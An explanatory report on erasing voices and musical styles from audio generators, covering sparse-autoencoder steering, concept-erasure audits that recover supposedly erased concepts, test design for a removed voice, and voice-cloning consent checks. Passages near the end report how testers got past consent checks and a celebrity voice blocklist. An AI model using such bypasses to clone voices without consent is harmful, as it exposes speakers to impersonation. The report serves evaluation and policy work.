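Another way to remove a style would be to find the internal features that produce it and switch them off. This might do less damage than retraining, which made MusicGen worse at generating music it was supposed to keep. Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025), in *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*, found thousands of candidate features in MusicGen, including some for genres and instruments. Strengthening a feature sometimes added the matching sound to the music, but they didn't test whether switching one off removes the sound.

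### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

A single number in a network's activations usually takes part in representing many different things, so it rarely has a clear meaning by itself. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, in the hope that each feature has one meaning. If x is the activation, the version that Singh and colleagues used works in three steps:

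1. The encoder computes a strength for every feature, h = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ). ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.
2. The software keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. Call the result z.
3. The decoder rebuilds the activation as x̂ = W_d z + b_d. Each column of W_d is the direction that belongs to one feature.

Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖², so the network has to learn features that describe activations well using only k features at a time.

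Suppose the activation is (3, 5) and there are four features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). For simplicity, let the encoder use the same directions as the decoder, with no b terms. The strengths are 3, 5, 5.8 and −0.6, and ReLU turns the last into 0. With k = 1, the autoencoder keeps only the strongest feature, the third, and the decoder returns 5.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.48, 4.64). The error is (3, 5) − (3.48, 4.64) = (−0.48, 0.36).

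Singh and colleagues ran about 160,000 clips, most about ten seconds long, through the small and large versions of MusicGen without text prompts. They recorded activations at five layers of each model and trained 40 autoencoders on them. Each autoencoder had 4 or 32 times as many features as there are numbers in an activation, up to 65,536 for the large model, and k was 32 or 100.

### Naming the features

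Singh and colleagues dropped most of the features as no use for labelling, because they were active in more than 25 per cent of the test tracks or in fewer than 1 per cent. Of the 4,697 that remained, half came from a single autoencoder on an early layer of the large model, and only 170 came from the 20 autoencoders for the small model. The total includes duplicates, since three autoencoders on the same layer each found a feature for distorted rock.

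One MusicGen frame lasts about 20 milliseconds, too short for anyone to recognise a style, so Singh and colleagues averaged each feature's strength over a whole track. They then used the ten tracks with the highest averages to label the feature in two ways. They played the tracks in a row to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which generated a name and description for what the tracks had in common. Separately, they used classifiers from the audio library Essentia to suggest tags for genre, mood and instrument.

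The features that Singh and colleagues checked and named by hand include hardstyle techno, baroque harpsichord, taiko drums and electric guitar solos. Others match sounds that have no standard name, such as single sustained notes on any instrument and the stiff, sentimental MIDI piano of pop ballads.

It isn't clear how many of the 4,697 features have a real meaning. The software proposes a name whatever the audio, and Singh and colleagues let the user decide how closely a label must match it. In a test, 80 people heard three clips for each feature and chose the best of several labels. Their average confidence was 3.96 out of 5 for the Essentia tags and 3.19 for Gemini's names. The test didn't include a comparison with unrelated clips, which people might also have labeled with some confidence.

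The labels also describe only the strongest examples. In a test set of 10,000 tracks, a retained feature would be active in between 100 and 2,500, but its label would be based on only the ten where it was most active. A feature labeled "baroque harpsichord" may be weakly active in a lot of music without a harpsichord, and switching it off would change that music too.

### Adding a feature to a simple melody

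Singh and colleagues steered MusicGen by adding a feature's direction to the activations while the model generated audio from the prompt "Simple melody". They used the highest strength the feature had reached on its top clips. They counted the steering as an improvement if the result was closer to those clips than the unsteered version was, as measured by CLAP, the network that compares sounds and descriptions.

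| Layer of MusicGen-Large | Features that improved, k = 32 | Features that improved, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 44 of 149 (30%) | 96 of 408 (24%) |
| 36 | 39 of 135 (29%) | 46 of 131 (35%) |
| 46 | 16 of 71 (23%) | 27 of 177 (15%) |

Overall, steering raised the similarity for 25 per cent of the features, whereas random changes might be expected to raise it about half the time. The figure is most likely this low because steering at full strength spoiled many of the clips. Lower strengths might have worked better.

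The listening test is more convincing because it compared steering with changes of the same size in random directions. Ten people each heard ten sets of clips and chose which version best matched an example of the target sound. They picked the steered version 66 times out of 100, and the unsteered and randomly changed versions 17 times each. The test shows that some features control the music, but it doesn't show that most do, because the features came from the 50 that had responded best.

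Features from deeper layers matched their labels better on average, but steering worked least often at layer 46, the deepest one tested. As with voices in VoxCPM2, the layer where a property is easiest to detect may be a poor place to change it.

### Pitch, loudness and brightness in audio codecs

In *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025) studied compressed audio rather than a generator's activations. They trained sparse autoencoders on the encoder outputs of two token codecs, EnCodec and WavTokenizer, and of DiffRhythm, a song generator that uses flow matching. They penalised the total strength of all the features instead of keeping only the top k.

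They give two reasons why this is harder with audio than with text. First, sound is so dense that a network has to compress it into tokens with no obvious meaning, so deleting one to see what changes reveals little compared with deleting a word. Second, language models are good at summarising what a set of texts has in common, but current audio models are less reliable at describing sounds.

Paek and colleagues therefore measured properties of the sound directly and trained linear probes to predict them from the features. The probes classified sounds into 66 pitches, 20 levels of loudness and 20 levels of brightness, a proxy for timbre.

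| Property | Probe accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Pitch | 75 to 87 |
| Loudness, EnCodec | 56 to 63 |
| Loudness, DiffRhythm and WavTokenizer | 17 to 49 |
| Brightness | 17 to 46 |

If all the levels were equally common, random guessing would be right about 1.5 per cent of the time for pitch and 5 per cent for the other two. Paek and colleagues conclude that the features line up with properties people can hear. They don't compare the features with probes on the original compressed audio, so it is unclear how much the autoencoder helped.

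They also edited a recording by adding the probe's direction for a chosen pitch, loudness or brightness, but they didn't try to remove anything. They report that each edit left the other properties mostly unchanged, but they give only one choral example and no scores.

These properties are much simpler than a style. Almost every musician uses the note C5, so the features that represent it can't distinguish one musician from another. It may be more useful to know when each property settles during generation. When DiffRhythm generated music for 500 prompts, using 32 steps for each, pitch settled first, at around step 21, followed by brightness and then loudness. An attempt to change a melody would probably have to start before step 21.

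### A few layers that carry the prompt's words

The strongest evidence about control comes from Staniszewski, Zaleska and colleagues (2026), in *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering*. They studied the cross-attention layers, through which a prompt's words influence the music, in three generators: AudioLDM2, Stable Audio Open and an earlier version of the song generator ACE-Step.

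They took descriptions of music and changed one word, for example from "violin" to "trumpet". They then generated music from the trumpet prompt but gave a single layer the violin prompt. If s is the similarity between the music and the word "violin", the impact of that layer is

impact = (s with violin in one layer − s with trumpet in all) / (s with violin in all − s with trumpet in all)

Suppose the similarity is 0.2 with the trumpet prompt in every layer, 0.6 with the violin prompt in every layer, and 0.4 with the violin prompt in layer 8 alone. The impact of layer 8 is then (0.4 − 0.2)/(0.6 − 0.2), or 0.5, so that layer alone produces half of the increase in similarity. The table shows averages over instruments, genres, moods, tempo and the singer's sex.

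| Generator | Cross-attention layers | Layers with the most impact |
|---|---|---|
| ACE-Step | 24 | 8 (0.49), 7 (0.29) |
| Stable Audio Open | 24 | 13 (0.51), 12 (0.22), 14 (0.12) |
| AudioLDM2 | 64 | 51 (0.36), 45 (0.33), 46 (0.15) |

Staniszewski and colleagues then compared ways of steering ACE-Step. The simplest method takes the average difference between activations for prompts with and without a concept, such as "a song, with piano" and "a song", and adds the resulting direction to the model's activations during generation. Another method trains sparse autoencoders on layers 7 and 8, picks the features that are much more active with the concept than without it, and sums their directions to steer the model.

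The main score is higher when a method changes the concept a lot and the rest of the track little. The sparse autoencoder scored 0.118 on average over nine concepts. The simple difference scored 0.104 when applied to layers 7 and 8, and 0.075 when applied to all layers. The standard errors are about 0.02, so neither method is clearly better on layers 7 and 8.

In a separate test, 32 listeners rated how well each method added the concept to the music without spoiling it. The simple difference on layers 7 and 8 scored 3.32 out of 5, and the sparse autoencoder scored 3.22. These were among the best ratings in the study, but only slightly above the middle of the scale.

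The study's piano results also suggest that the activations that best reveal a concept may not be the best ones for controlling it. One rival method selects the parts of the activations that differ most consistently between prompts with and without the concept. For piano, 59 per cent of its selections were in layer 22 and only 2.4 per cent were in layers 7 and 8. Restricting the method to layers 7 and 8 raised its score from 0.049 to 0.102.

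### Taking the piano out

Staniszewski and colleagues also steered in the opposite direction by subtracting what they had added. For seven of the nine concepts, this meant moving towards an alternative, such as from jazz to rock or from a female singer to a male one. For the other two, piano and violin, they tried to remove the instrument without naming a replacement. The scores below measure the concept with MuQ, a network trained on music.

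| Method | Adding piano | Removing piano | Adding violin | Removing violin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder, layers 7 and 8 | 0.196 | 0.084 | 0.181 | 0.078 |
| Simple difference, layers 7 and 8 | 0.141 | 0.073 | 0.147 | 0.068 |
| Simple difference, all layers | 0.060 | 0.044 | 0.071 | 0.025 |

With the sparse autoencoder, removing either instrument scored about 43 per cent as high as adding it. Part of the gap may come from the 100 test prompts, which ranged from Irish jigs to industrial techno. Many of the unsteered tracks probably had no piano to remove. A fairer test would use only prompts that reliably produce a piano.

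The score also measures how far the similarity to "a piano song" fell, and that similarity could fall if the piano were merely quieter, not gone. Staniszewski and colleagues don't report how many tracks still had an audible piano. Still, they came closer than any of the other studies to removing a musical concept from a generator's output. None of the studies tried to remove an artist's style.

### Why adding a style doesn't show how to remove it

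A feature that makes the music sound like jazz when added may not remove jazz when switched off, because other features may also be able to produce it. For example, if either of two features can produce the sound of a particular guitarist, switching one off changes nothing while the other is still active.

In Stable Audio Open, steering the three layers with the most impact gave a score of 0.742 for piano, while steering only the other 21 gave 0.383, about half as much. A developer who blocked piano in just those three layers might therefore still get piano through the rest. In ACE-Step, steering the layers other than 7 and 8 had no effect for piano, so blocking it in those two might be more effective.

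Switching off a feature also leaves behind whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. In the earlier example, subtracting the third feature from (3, 5) leaves (−0.48, 0.36), the part that the autoencoder missed. The autoencoders for ACE-Step missed 22 per cent of the variance in layer 7's activations and 24 per cent in layer 8's. Nobody knows how much of a musician's style that remainder contains.

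Lyrics may also lead a generator to produce a style, as Vohra and colleagues' results suggest. If a generator doesn't respond to an artist's name, no pair of prompts can locate that artist's style, even if the generator learned it from recordings.

### One artist, many shared features

Singh and colleagues' method would probably have discarded a feature for a single artist even if MusicGen had one. They kept only features active in at least 1 per cent of tracks, which would be 1,600 clips in a collection of 160,000, and few artists have that many. The filter makes sense for finding general musical concepts, but finding one musician's style would require searching the rare features it removes.

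A model may not have a feature for a particular artist. Even for a whole genre, jazz, steering ACE-Step worked best with 70 features, 50 from layer 7 and 20 from layer 8. The best number of features for each of the nine concepts ranged from 25 for piano to 510 for mood.

*Steering Dense Music Retrieval with Open-Vocabulary Concept Discovery* (Guinot, Riou and colleagues, 2026) found the same spread in networks for music search. The team, from Universal Music Group and Queen Mary University of London, trained sparse autoencoders on the vectors these networks use to represent recordings. When they compared the features with about 300 tags for genres, moods, instruments, uses and eras, they found that a tag rarely matched just one feature.

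Choosing features by their match to a word also worked badly. When Guinot and colleagues used those features to detect which recordings had a tag, the AUC was about 0.5, no better than guessing. Looking instead for a small set of features that together rebuilt the tag's vector while staying close to the vectors of real recordings raised the AUC to between 0.65 and 0.80. A developer who searched for an artist's features by name could therefore easily switch off the wrong ones.

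They also tested suppression, for requests such as finding similar songs without the guitar. Stronger suppression changed more of the search results' other qualities, although their method changed them less than choosing features by name did. The experiment changed which existing recordings the search returned, so it doesn't show that a generator would stop producing the sound.

Their measure of side effects is also more lenient than a removal test should be. It gives less weight to changes in tags that often occur with the target, so adding electric guitar can also bring in more rock without a large penalty. That is sensible for search, but a developer who removed one guitarist's style from a generator would need to check for damage to rock in general.

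Switching off the features that make up an artist's style could damage a lot of other music. Suppose the style combines three features, each active in 10 per cent of all music, independently of the others. All three occur together in only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent, of music. Switching them all off everywhere would change any music with at least one of them, which is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent.

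The software could instead act only when all three features are active together. This would spare most other music but still affect anyone else who uses the same combination. None of these music studies tried such a rule. Image research is further ahead. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) shows examples of using sparse autoencoder features to erase artists' styles and celebrities from an image generator, alongside pictures from unrelated prompts.

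Like TruS, all of these methods act only while the generator runs. A permanent change would have to alter the weights, which looks difficult given the layers that Staniszewski and colleagues located. Earlier studies of image generators had found largely separate components for different kinds of concept, but in ACE-Step the same two layers control instruments, genre, mood, tempo and the singer's sex. A careless edit to remove one style there could therefore damage the generator's response to almost any prompt.

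## How to check that a voice or style is gone

A developer who reports that a voice is gone from a generator could mean any of three things:

1. The model no longer produces the voice on ordinary requests, such as a clean clip of the erased speaker with a new sentence to speak.
2. No other request can make the model produce the voice.
3. The model's weights no longer contain the information.

Each claim needs its own evidence, and nearly all the experiments on voices test only ordinary requests.

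Researchers often describe erasure more broadly than they define or test it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) describes erasure as preventing a concept from appearing "across all inputs", but its formal definition covers only prompts that include the concept. In their work on VoiceBox, Kim and colleagues write that a provider must ensure that erased voices "cannot be regenerated under any circumstances", but they tested the model only with ordinary clips, apart from one attempt to train the voices back in.

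The claim about the weights is odd for voices. If a person is not in the training data, the weights contain nothing about them until the removal retrains the model to recognise them, which makes the claim false. The claim makes more sense for a song that a music generator has memorised. The Munich court's order against Suno depends on it, because the order forbids storing the songs in a model.

### What a similarity score can miss

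Even tests with ordinary requests need a reliable way to recognise the voice, and most of the removal experiments rely on a single speaker verifier. Francis, Netzorg and colleagues (2026) show in *No-Shot Text-to-Speech* that results can depend heavily on which verifier is used. They cloned 14 speakers who don't identify as cisgender and 14 whom they presumed to be cisgender, using six generators, and scored the clones with three verifiers. For the generator Zonos, one verifier scored the first group's clones as closer to their references than the second group's, another gave the opposite result, and the third showed no clear difference.

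They also asked 16 people to rate how similar clones were to their references, from 0 to 100, for four speakers from each group. The table shows five of the generators with the presumed cisgender speakers.

| Generator | ECAPA-TDNN | TitaNet-L | ReDimNet-M | Listeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F5-TTS | 0.712 | 0.757 | 0.752 | 67.8 |
| CosyVoice 2 | 0.716 | 0.765 | 0.735 | 56.1 |
| Zonos | 0.624 | 0.698 | 0.669 | 50.1 |
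| XTTS | 0.529 | 0.635 | 0.596 | 55.0 |
| LinaSpeech | 0.457 | 0.533 | 0.472 | 58.9 |

LinaSpeech's clones scored much lower than any other system's on all three verifiers, but listeners rated them about as highly as CosyVoice 2's. If a removal method had lowered similarity from CosyVoice 2's level to LinaSpeech's, all three verifiers would have shown a large improvement, but these listeners might not have heard any. Four speakers are too few to show how common this is, but the result does mean that agreement between several verifiers can't replace a listening test.

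The disagreement arises partly because developers train verifiers to decide whether two recordings come from the same person, not to judge how alike two people sound. In *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained verifiers in 35 different ways and compared their scores with listeners' ratings of how alike pairs of different people sounded. The ratings came from *VoxSim* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2024), which has nearly 70,000 ratings for about 41,000 pairs of recordings. A verifier's error rate was almost unrelated to how well it agreed with listeners (a correlation of 0.07). For example, two versions of the verifier ECAPA-TDNN had the same error rate, 1.47 per cent, but their correlations with the listeners' ratings were 0.11 and 0.41.

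The verifiers that agreed best with listeners spread voices over fewer dimensions. When Chen, Dong and colleagues shrank one verifier's vectors from 192 numbers to three, its correlation with listeners rose from 0.08 to 0.74. But verifiers with vectors that small had error rates of 13 to 37 per cent, so they would be poor at detecting a particular person. A removal test may therefore need one kind of verifier to detect the erased speaker and another to find people who sound like them.

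Verifiers also respond to recording length and noise, which have nothing to do with identity. Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis*, split each speaker's recordings into two groups and measured how well a verifier could tell the groups apart. They used the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common. It should be 50 per cent here, because both groups come from the same person. With ECAPA-TDNN it was 34 per cent when the recordings were split into shorter and longer ones. It was also 34 per cent when moderate white noise was added to one group, and 5 per cent when the noise was as loud as the speech. A removal method that only made the output noisier could therefore appear to have changed the speaker.

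The similarity score can also be low when the model still reproduces part of the voice. Carbonneau and colleagues found that speaker verifiers represent pitch and timbre well but mostly miss speaking rate and rhythm. VoiceBox takes its timing partly from the reference recording, so an erased speaker's rhythm could survive removal with little effect on the score.

Averages can hide rare failures completely. Suppose a model answers 99 per cent of requests for an erased voice with a stranger's voice, which scores 0.09, and 1 per cent with a good clone, which scores 0.66. The average is

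0.99 × 0.09 + 0.01 × 0.66 = 0.096

which nobody would distinguish from 0.09. AUC, which Trachu and colleagues used to compare erased and retained speakers, would barely change either. If the clones scored like those of retained speakers and everything else was perfectly separated, it would fall from 1 to 0.995. Forget Set Similarity does report a maximum, but only over the people on the list. It then averages that maximum over all the outputs, so it could hide a rare leak as well.

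### Audits of image generators

Researchers have tested removal much more rigorously in image generators than in audio generators. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) tests seven methods for erasing ten kinds of object and three artists' styles from Stable Diffusion. The researchers gave the altered models ordinary prompts for the erased concepts, then ran several kinds of harder test that left the weights unchanged. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the concept in pictures from the ordinary prompts and from one of the harder tests. The last column is for concepts that the model should have kept.

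| Method | Erased, ordinary prompts (%) | Erased, harder test (%) | Unrelated concepts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 52.8 |
| Task vectors | 2.2 | 6.2 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 52.2 |

Every method seems to work on ordinary prompts. In a harder test, three of seven models still produced the erased concept in more than half of the pictures. The methods used on those three had stopped ordinary prompts from producing the concept but had not removed it from the model.

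Lu and colleagues call this avoidance, and distinguish it from removal that makes the concept unlikely in any context. The most robust methods also did the most damage to unrelated concepts. A method that does well in one hard test may also do worse in another. STEREO held recognition to 6.3 per cent in the test shown in the table, but recognition was 21.2 per cent in another.

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (November 2026), Shi, Wei and colleagues published an audit that works on the model's activations. They tried six erasure methods on 13 concepts and kept the 67 of 78 combinations that had enough usable test cases. A case was usable only if the original model drew the concept and the altered model didn't. In about a fifth of all candidate cases, the altered model still drew the concept on an ordinary prompt, which is the easiest test.

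For the rest, they used sparse autoencoders to compare the two models' activations, then used information from the original model to change the altered model's activations, without changing the weights or prompts. As a control, they made matched changes to randomly chosen features. To count a concept as recovered, they required a detector to find it in at least 20 percentage points more pictures than with the control, in scenes they hadn't used to build the intervention. They also required a significance test to favour the intervention.

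By that standard, concepts came back in 40 of the 67 combinations: 26 of 28 for objects and nudity, 9 of 20 for copyrighted characters and logos, and 5 of 19 for artistic styles.

The total of 40 is generous because Shi and colleagues ran the audit in two versions and counted a recovery if either worked. Separately, the versions recovered 22 and 37. They also made some choices after seeing test results, and they describe the experiment as exploratory. For a cat erased with UCE, the recovery rate was 76 per cent in the main experiment. In a fresh test with the intervention fixed beforehand, the detector found a cat in only 7 of 48 pictures, or 15 per cent, compared with none for the control, which is below their own 20-point margin. In another fresh test on a different generator, the intervention produced 11 successes out of 48 and the control produced 8.

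The detectors also made mistakes, sometimes accepting pictures that showed cat fur but no cat. Three people judged a sample from the cat test and accepted 10 of 20 pictures made with the intervention and 1 of 20 from the control. This supports the finding that the intervention recovered cats, but nobody checked the other concepts this way.

Recovering a concept also may not show that the altered model's weights retained it. The intervention carries information from the original model and could produce the concept even when the prompt didn't mention it, so a recovered cat may come partly from the intervention. A failed recovery is also weak evidence that the concept is gone. For Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner, a different intervention worked better than the main one, so the low count for styles may partly reflect the choice of intervention. Shi and colleagues leave open how much information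 remains after erasure.

### What should carry over to audio

Unlearning in audio generators should also look weaker on harder tests than on ordinary ones. Teacher-guided unlearning deliberately trains VoiceBox to avoid certain voices by recognising the speakers and answering in another voice. The model can still copy voices in general, so an erased voice is safe only as long as the model recognises the speaker. Low similarity to the speaker's voice on clean audiobook clips is weak evidence that the model will recognise that speaker on a noisy phone call.

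The trade-off between thorough removal and side effects probably carries over to audio too. In Lu and colleagues' harder test, gradient ascent was the most thorough method and among the most damaging to other concepts. It also damaged retained voices in VoiceBox and other music in MusicGen, although it didn't remove its targets well in those experiments.

The recovery rates shouldn't be applied to voices, because an image generator produces a cat from its weights, while a voice generator copies the voice in a reference recording. Music generators are more comparable to image generators. Nobody appears to have run either kind of audit on an audio generator after removing a voice or style.

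Further training is the one area where both fields have evidence. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) say in *ROVER* that existing methods for removing people's identities from image generators can weaken or fail when attackers try to make the model relearn those identities. Similarly, Kim and colleagues trained voices back into VoiceBox. To learn from such a test whether the weights still held a voice or song, researchers would have to give the same training to a model that had never contained it. If the altered model learned it faster, some of the information had probably remained.

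### A test for one erased voice

No experiment has yet done everything needed to show that one person's voice is gone from an audio generator. A reasonable test using ordinary requests would work as follows.

1. The testers write down the pass mark, the number of outputs and the definition of a leak before generating anything. A leak is an output that listeners take for the erased speaker. The fall from 76 to 15 per cent in the cat test shows why this matters, although the two tests may have differed in other ways.
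2. The erased speaker makes new recordings that the developer hasn't used, on several days and with different microphones, including a phone. Some should be in another language, if the speaker has one, and some should be sung. The published voice-removal experiments don't appear to have tested singing, or requests that switch language.
3. The model generates speech from each recording. The original model does the same, and so does the original model with strangers' recordings in place of the erased speaker's. These controls show how the test scores a successful clone and a voice that is certainly someone else's.
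4. At least three verifiers score every output, because the result may depend on which one is used. *An Exploration of ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector Speaker Representations in Zero-shot Multi-speaker TTS* (2025) used four for the same reason. None of the verifiers should share a network with the generator. The testers set each verifier's threshold from real recordings of the erased speaker and of strangers. They match the length, noise and tonal balance of the clips first, as Carbonneau and colleagues recommend.
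5. Listeners who know the speaker hear the outputs mixed with the controls and with real recordings, without being told which is which. For each one they answer whether it is that person. This is closer to the harm than a rating from 1 to 5, and people who know the speaker can notice habits of rhythm and pronunciation that strangers miss.
6. The testers repeat the procedure with retained speakers who sound like the erased one, and check that the model still copies them.

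The verifiers supplement the listeners' judgments. If listeners hear no leak but a verifier gives some outputs a high score, more listeners should hear those outputs. An output that is just noise should count as a fault, even though it isn't a leak.

Speakers who sound like the removed voice need a separate pass mark. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the generator has lost fewer than 5 per cent of these speakers' voices, testers need to test 59 of them and find no losses. The closest 1 per cent of the 7,000 speakers in LibriHeavy would supply about 70. A verifier trained to agree with listeners could choose them, and listeners could confirm the choice.

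### How many outputs a 1 per cent limit needs

Suppose the pass mark is that fewer than 1 per cent of outputs leak the voice. If the true leak rate is p and the outputs are independent, the chance of seeing no leak in n outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For the test to rule out a rate of 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, this chance must be at most 5 per cent when p is 0.01:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

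The testers therefore need 299 outputs with no leaks. With only 100 outputs and no leaks, they could rule out only leak rates of about 3 per cent or more.

A test that allows no leaks would fail many good models, because listeners make mistakes. Suppose five people judge each output, the majority decides, and each person mistakes 5 per cent of other voices for the erased speaker's. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be wrong about 0.1 per cent of the time, so even a perfect removal will appear to leak at that rate. Allowing one or two leaks makes the test fairer but requires more outputs.

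| Leaks allowed | Outputs needed | Chance that a model with an apparent rate of 0.1% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |

The best choice is probably to test 628 outputs and allow at most two leaks. Listeners can miss real leaks, and the hidden clones from the original model show how often they do. If listeners catch only 80 per cent of those clones, the test has to rule out an apparent leak rate of 0.8 per cent, which takes 785 outputs.

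Each output should come from a different recording. If the model fails to recognise the speaker in a clip, it will probably reproduce the voice every time it is given that clip, so ten outputs from the same clip may provide little more evidence than one. A set of 628 three-second clips requires about 31 minutes of new speech. Kim and colleagues kept about five minutes per speaker for evaluation, enough for 100 clips. Lee and colleagues also set aside five minutes in their test on F5-TTS's training speakers.

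The limit applies only to the mix of requests in the test. If 5 per cent of the clips are sung and the model leaks on 10 per cent of those, singing adds only 0.5 percentage points to the overall rate, and the model may pass. To set the same limit separately for ordinary speech, another language and singing, the testers need 628 outputs of each, or 1,884 in total. With five judgments per output, that is 9,420 judgments before controls. That is a lot for the speaker's friends and family, so strangers trained on recordings of the speaker might have to make most of them.

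A limit of 1 per cent may also be too weak for a public service. At that rate, an impersonator who tries 100 different clips of the same person has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, and can keep the best result. Ruling out a rate of 0.01 per cent would take almost 30,000 outputs without a leak. Listeners couldn't judge that many, so verifiers would have to select which ones listeners hear.

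No number of random requests can show that a voice is gone, because someone trying to recover it won't choose requests at random. The best available evidence would come from independent testers who have access to the weights and spend a fixed amount of time trying to recover the voice. If they fail, the developer could report that they failed in that time, which is a much narrower claim than saying nobody can recover it.

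### Why a musical style has no pass mark

The voice test works because listeners' answers can be checked. A real recording either is or isn't of the erased speaker, so testers can measure how often listeners recognise that person and how often they mistake someone else for them. Answers about style can't be checked this way, because musicians share styles. If a listener says that a new song sounds like Tom Waits, no record of who made it can show that the listener is wrong.

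It is also often unclear what erasing a style should remove. Lu and colleagues raise this problem by asking whether erasing Van Gogh's style should also erase Edvard Munch's. In Shi and colleagues' audit, all five cases of a recovered style involved Georges Seurat, under different erasure methods. When they checked two of these cases, the detector's result was sensitive to whether "pointillism", the technique of painting in small dots, was among the possible labels. Other painters also used pointillism, so a detector that can't distinguish the technique from Seurat's own style can't show whether his style is gone.

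Automatic measures don't provide reliable reference points for setting a pass mark either. The same detectors recognised the intended style in only 47 per cent of the original model's Monet-style images and 68 per cent of its Van Gogh-style images, but they recognised all of its cat images. In music, even the better of Vohra and colleagues' two classifiers got most real recordings wrong. A low score after removal could therefore mean that the style is gone or that the classifier never recognised it well.

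A limit of 1 per cent would make no sense for a style, because some songs would resemble an artist's work even if the generator had never trained on it. Suppose a music generator had never trained on a particular guitarist, and listeners still thought 8 per cent of its blues songs sounded like her, because she learned from the same older players as everyone else. A model with all influence of her recordings removed should also score about 8 per cent. Reaching 1 per cent would mean removing some of what the model learned from other musicians.

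The proper comparison is therefore with a model trained without her recordings, which a developer rarely has. A match would show only that her recordings no longer influence the model. If she wants the model to produce nothing that resembles her music, someone has to decide how much resemblance is too much. She and the developer could agree in a contract on a panel of listeners and a maximum resemblance score, but another musician could reasonably choose a different maximum.

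A single song is easier to test for than a voice or style, because software can compare a generated melody with the original note by note. But experts and judges can still disagree about whether two songs are too similar, as they did in the dispute over "Blurred Lines".

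## Consent checks, filters and watermarks compared with removal from the model

Suppose Anna asks a provider to stop its model from speaking in her voice. The provider could try to remove her voice from the weights. It could instead leave the model unchanged and require proof of consent before cloning anyone, or refuse reference recordings that match her voice. Many companies also mark generated speech as synthetic. This wouldn't stop the model from imitating Anna, but it could help her prove later that a recording is fake.

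### Asking the speaker first

A consent check requires anyone who wants to clone a voice to prove that the speaker agrees. The user supplies the reference recording and a second recording in which the speaker gives permission. Software then checks the words in the second recording and compares the voices in both.

OpenAI uses this method for custom voices made from recordings of up to 60 seconds. The speaker reads a fixed sentence, available in 16 languages, to claim ownership of the voice and give consent. The upload fails if the speaker departs from the script or if the voice in the reference recording differs from the one in the consent recording. Only customers OpenAI considers eligible can use the feature.

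Microsoft requires speakers to state their own name and the name of the company that will use the voice, so a recording made for one company can't easily pass as consent for another. OpenAI's consent statement names only OpenAI, so it doesn't tie the consent to a particular customer.

With a consent check, Anna doesn't have to ask for protection or know that the service exists. The check also makes only one comparison per request, so at a false match rate of 0.1 per cent, a random impersonator who reads the statement aloud has one chance in 1,000 of passing as Anna, however many other people the service protects. Under the same assumptions, a list of 1,000 blocked voices would wrongly stop 63 per cent of users.

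Many companies have used much weaker checks. In 2025 the American non-profit Consumer Reports tried to clone an employee's voice from public audio with six products. Brookman (2025), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, told a Senate subcommittee that the organisation easily succeeded with four. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo asked users only to tick a box or similarly declare that they had the right to clone the voice. Descript and Resemble AI required a spoken phrase. NBC Miami reports that Consumer Reports got past Resemble AI's check by playing a recording from a computer, and describes only Descript's safeguard as somewhat effective.

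These results may be out of date, but the problem seems to persist. Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026) alleges, based on the advocacy group's own tests, that Speechify now shows users a script but doesn't check whether they read it. ElevenLabs' *Safety* page lists verification as a requirement for Professional Voice Cloning, for which the company recommends at least 30 minutes of audio. The page doesn't mention one for instant cloning, for which the company recommends only one or two minutes.

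Brookman recommends a unique script, which would stop an impersonator from reusing an old recording of Anna. It wouldn't stop someone who cloned her voice with another generator and had the clone read the script. NBC Miami notes this weakness even in Descript's check. Every published model that can copy Anna's voice therefore makes consent checks on other services less reliable.

Consent checks can also reject the voice's actual owner. ElevenLabs' *What can I do if I failed to verify my Professional Voice* page tells users who fail every attempt to wait 24 hours or contact support. It advises them to match the speaking style and sound of the original recordings, and warns that reading a line twice can cause a failure.

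Consent checks that require a spoken statement are hardest on people who can no longer speak. ElevenLabs lists restoring voices lost to accident or illness among the benefits of its technology, but someone who has lost their voice may have only old recordings. A provider would need another way to confirm their identity and consent.

Once the generator's weights are published, users can bypass all of these measures. The consent check, for example, is separate software that runs before the generator, so anyone who downloads the generator can leave it out.

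### Blocking a list of voices

A blocked-voice list lets users clone anyone except the people on it. ElevenLabs introduced one after a political consultant used its product to make the fake Biden robocall. It limited the list to "no-go voices", those it considered especially high-risk. Journalists soon cloned Biden's voice anyway, as reported in 404 Media's *ElevenLabs Block on Cloning Biden's Voice Easily Bypassed*. The company still blocks celebrity and other high-risk voices, and acknowledges that its safeguards sometimes stop legitimate users or miss malicious ones.

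Such a list probably wouldn't include Anna, who isn't famous. ElevenLabs' *Prohibited Use Policy*, updated in October 2026, lets her report unauthorised use of her voice, but she would first have to discover it. The company may then remove content or suspend the user's account. The policy doesn't commit the company to blocking future clones of her voice.

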